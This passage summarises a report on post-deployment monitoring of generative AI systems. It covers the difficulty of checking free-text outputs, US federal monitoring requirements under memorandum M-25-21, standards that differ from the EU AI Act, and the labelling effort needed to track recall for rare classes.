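The report collects views and published findings, and does not measure how many organisations monitor their models or how well. It focuses on generative systems, such as those that write text, although Rao and colleagues consider its concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning. Some of the problems it describes are harder for generative systems, because a free-text answer may have no single correct version to compare it with. An image classifier with a fixed list of classes is simpler to check, and the main difficulty is paying people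 to label enough images.

Some organisations have to monitor their systems whether or not suitable standards exist. For example, Rao and colleagues cite a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, that sets continuous monitoring requirements for US federal agencies. They also cite a finding that international technical standards define AI systems differently from the EU AI Act, which may make it harder for companies to use those standards to show they comply with the Act.

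NIST lists how often to monitor as an open question. For rare classes, the labelling required limits how often a team can check accuracy. If a class makes up 1% of images, a team would have to label almost 1,000 random images every day to detect a fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.80 within a week.
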